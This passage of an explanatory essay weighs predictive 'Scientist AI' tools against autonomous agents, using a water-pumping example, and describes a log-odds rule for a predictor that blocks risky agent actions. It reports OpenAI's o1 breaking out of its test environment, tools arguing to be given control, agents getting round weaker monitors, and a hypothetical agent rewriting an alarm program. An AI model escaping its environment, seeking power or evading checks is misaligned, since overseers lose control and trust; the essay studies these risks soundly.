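4. Go back to line 1.

The predictor gives honest probabilities throughout and has no goals, but the company now has an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility in their 2025 paper and conclude that technical safeguards can't prevent it without laws and other social controls.

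A tool might even recommend that it be given the power to act. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and that the AI is one of the most valuable of these. If the water company asked its software how to reduce the cost of failures at night, the software could truthfully answer that the company should connect it to the pump controls.

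A stronger claim is that tools become more like agents even if nobody builds a loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems and given it tools, so the example is evidence against the idea that developers can simply choose to have a docile tool, but it doesn't show what would happen with a system trained only to predict. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* nevertheless predicts that Scientist AI will fail in the same ways as agents, and also expresses doubt that the training method would work.

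The loop is less of an objection for the water company than for the world as a whole, because the company can keep its analysis software on a network with no connection to the pumps, and an engineer would notice if somebody added one. But the company can't control what others do with a predictor they can download. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that better planning tools would also make later agents more capable, so a safe tool could speed up the arrival of dangerous agents.

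LawZero now plans to go beyond prediction. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero describes such extensions as current research, and the published safety argument excludes them. Wiblin also mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

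### A check on systems that act

A predictor that can't act could still prevent harm by checking the actions that agents propose. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI between an agent's proposal and the execution of that proposal, alongside independent verification and other controls. Before a consequential action, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, as well as the uncertainty.

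The 2026 safety paper gives a precise rule for releasing an answer, which a company could adapt to actions. If H is a harmful event that people have specified, the rule compares its log-odds with and without the release:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

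Suppose the water company's agent proposes to stop pump 1 after pump 2 has failed to start. The predictor gives a 95% chance that the town loses its water if the agent goes ahead and 2% if it doesn't. Δ is then 6.8, far above an example threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, so the check blocks the command. The check might take a few seconds, well within the 58 seconds the company has when a bearing is seizing, so it could review actions that a person would be too slow to review.

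The rule needs some changes before it suits a pumping station. Log-odds measure relative changes, so a rise in the risk of an outage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 counts as much as a rise from 1% to 9%, even though the second adds about 900 times as much expected damage. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an action is the cautious choice. If a bearing is seizing, blocking the stop command may destroy the pump, so the company would have to define a safe fallback, such as calling an engineer and trying pump 2 again.

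According to the 2025 paper, the predictor must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find ways around it. The predictor can't catch an error it shares with the agent. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, both may wrongly conclude that pump 2 is running.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues accept some systems that act, but argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They oppose developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They see a better balance of risks and benefits in semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, though they say the balance depends on the task and on what people actually do.

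Gwern's essay contains an argument for the other side, that people can make a good system worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, people contributed less, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern also notes that human error now causes most airline accidents. This doesn't account for the accidents that pilots prevent, and Gwern concludes only that pilots' net effect on safety is unclear.

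These examples count against requiring a person in every decision, but not against the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose. A chess program can only make legal moves and can't change the rules, however well it plays. The vibration switch works without a person but stays within limits that an engineer set, so the ban wouldn't affect it. The ban would affect an agent that could rewrite the station's alarm program to keep the maintenance bill down.

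Gwern also predicts that competition will wear down any such restriction, as firms and armies with faster systems overtake the rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue about what people should do, not what they will do, so both could be right. Competitive pressure also varies between industries. A trading firm that waits for a person to act loses the trade to a faster rival, but a water company usually has no rival in its town.
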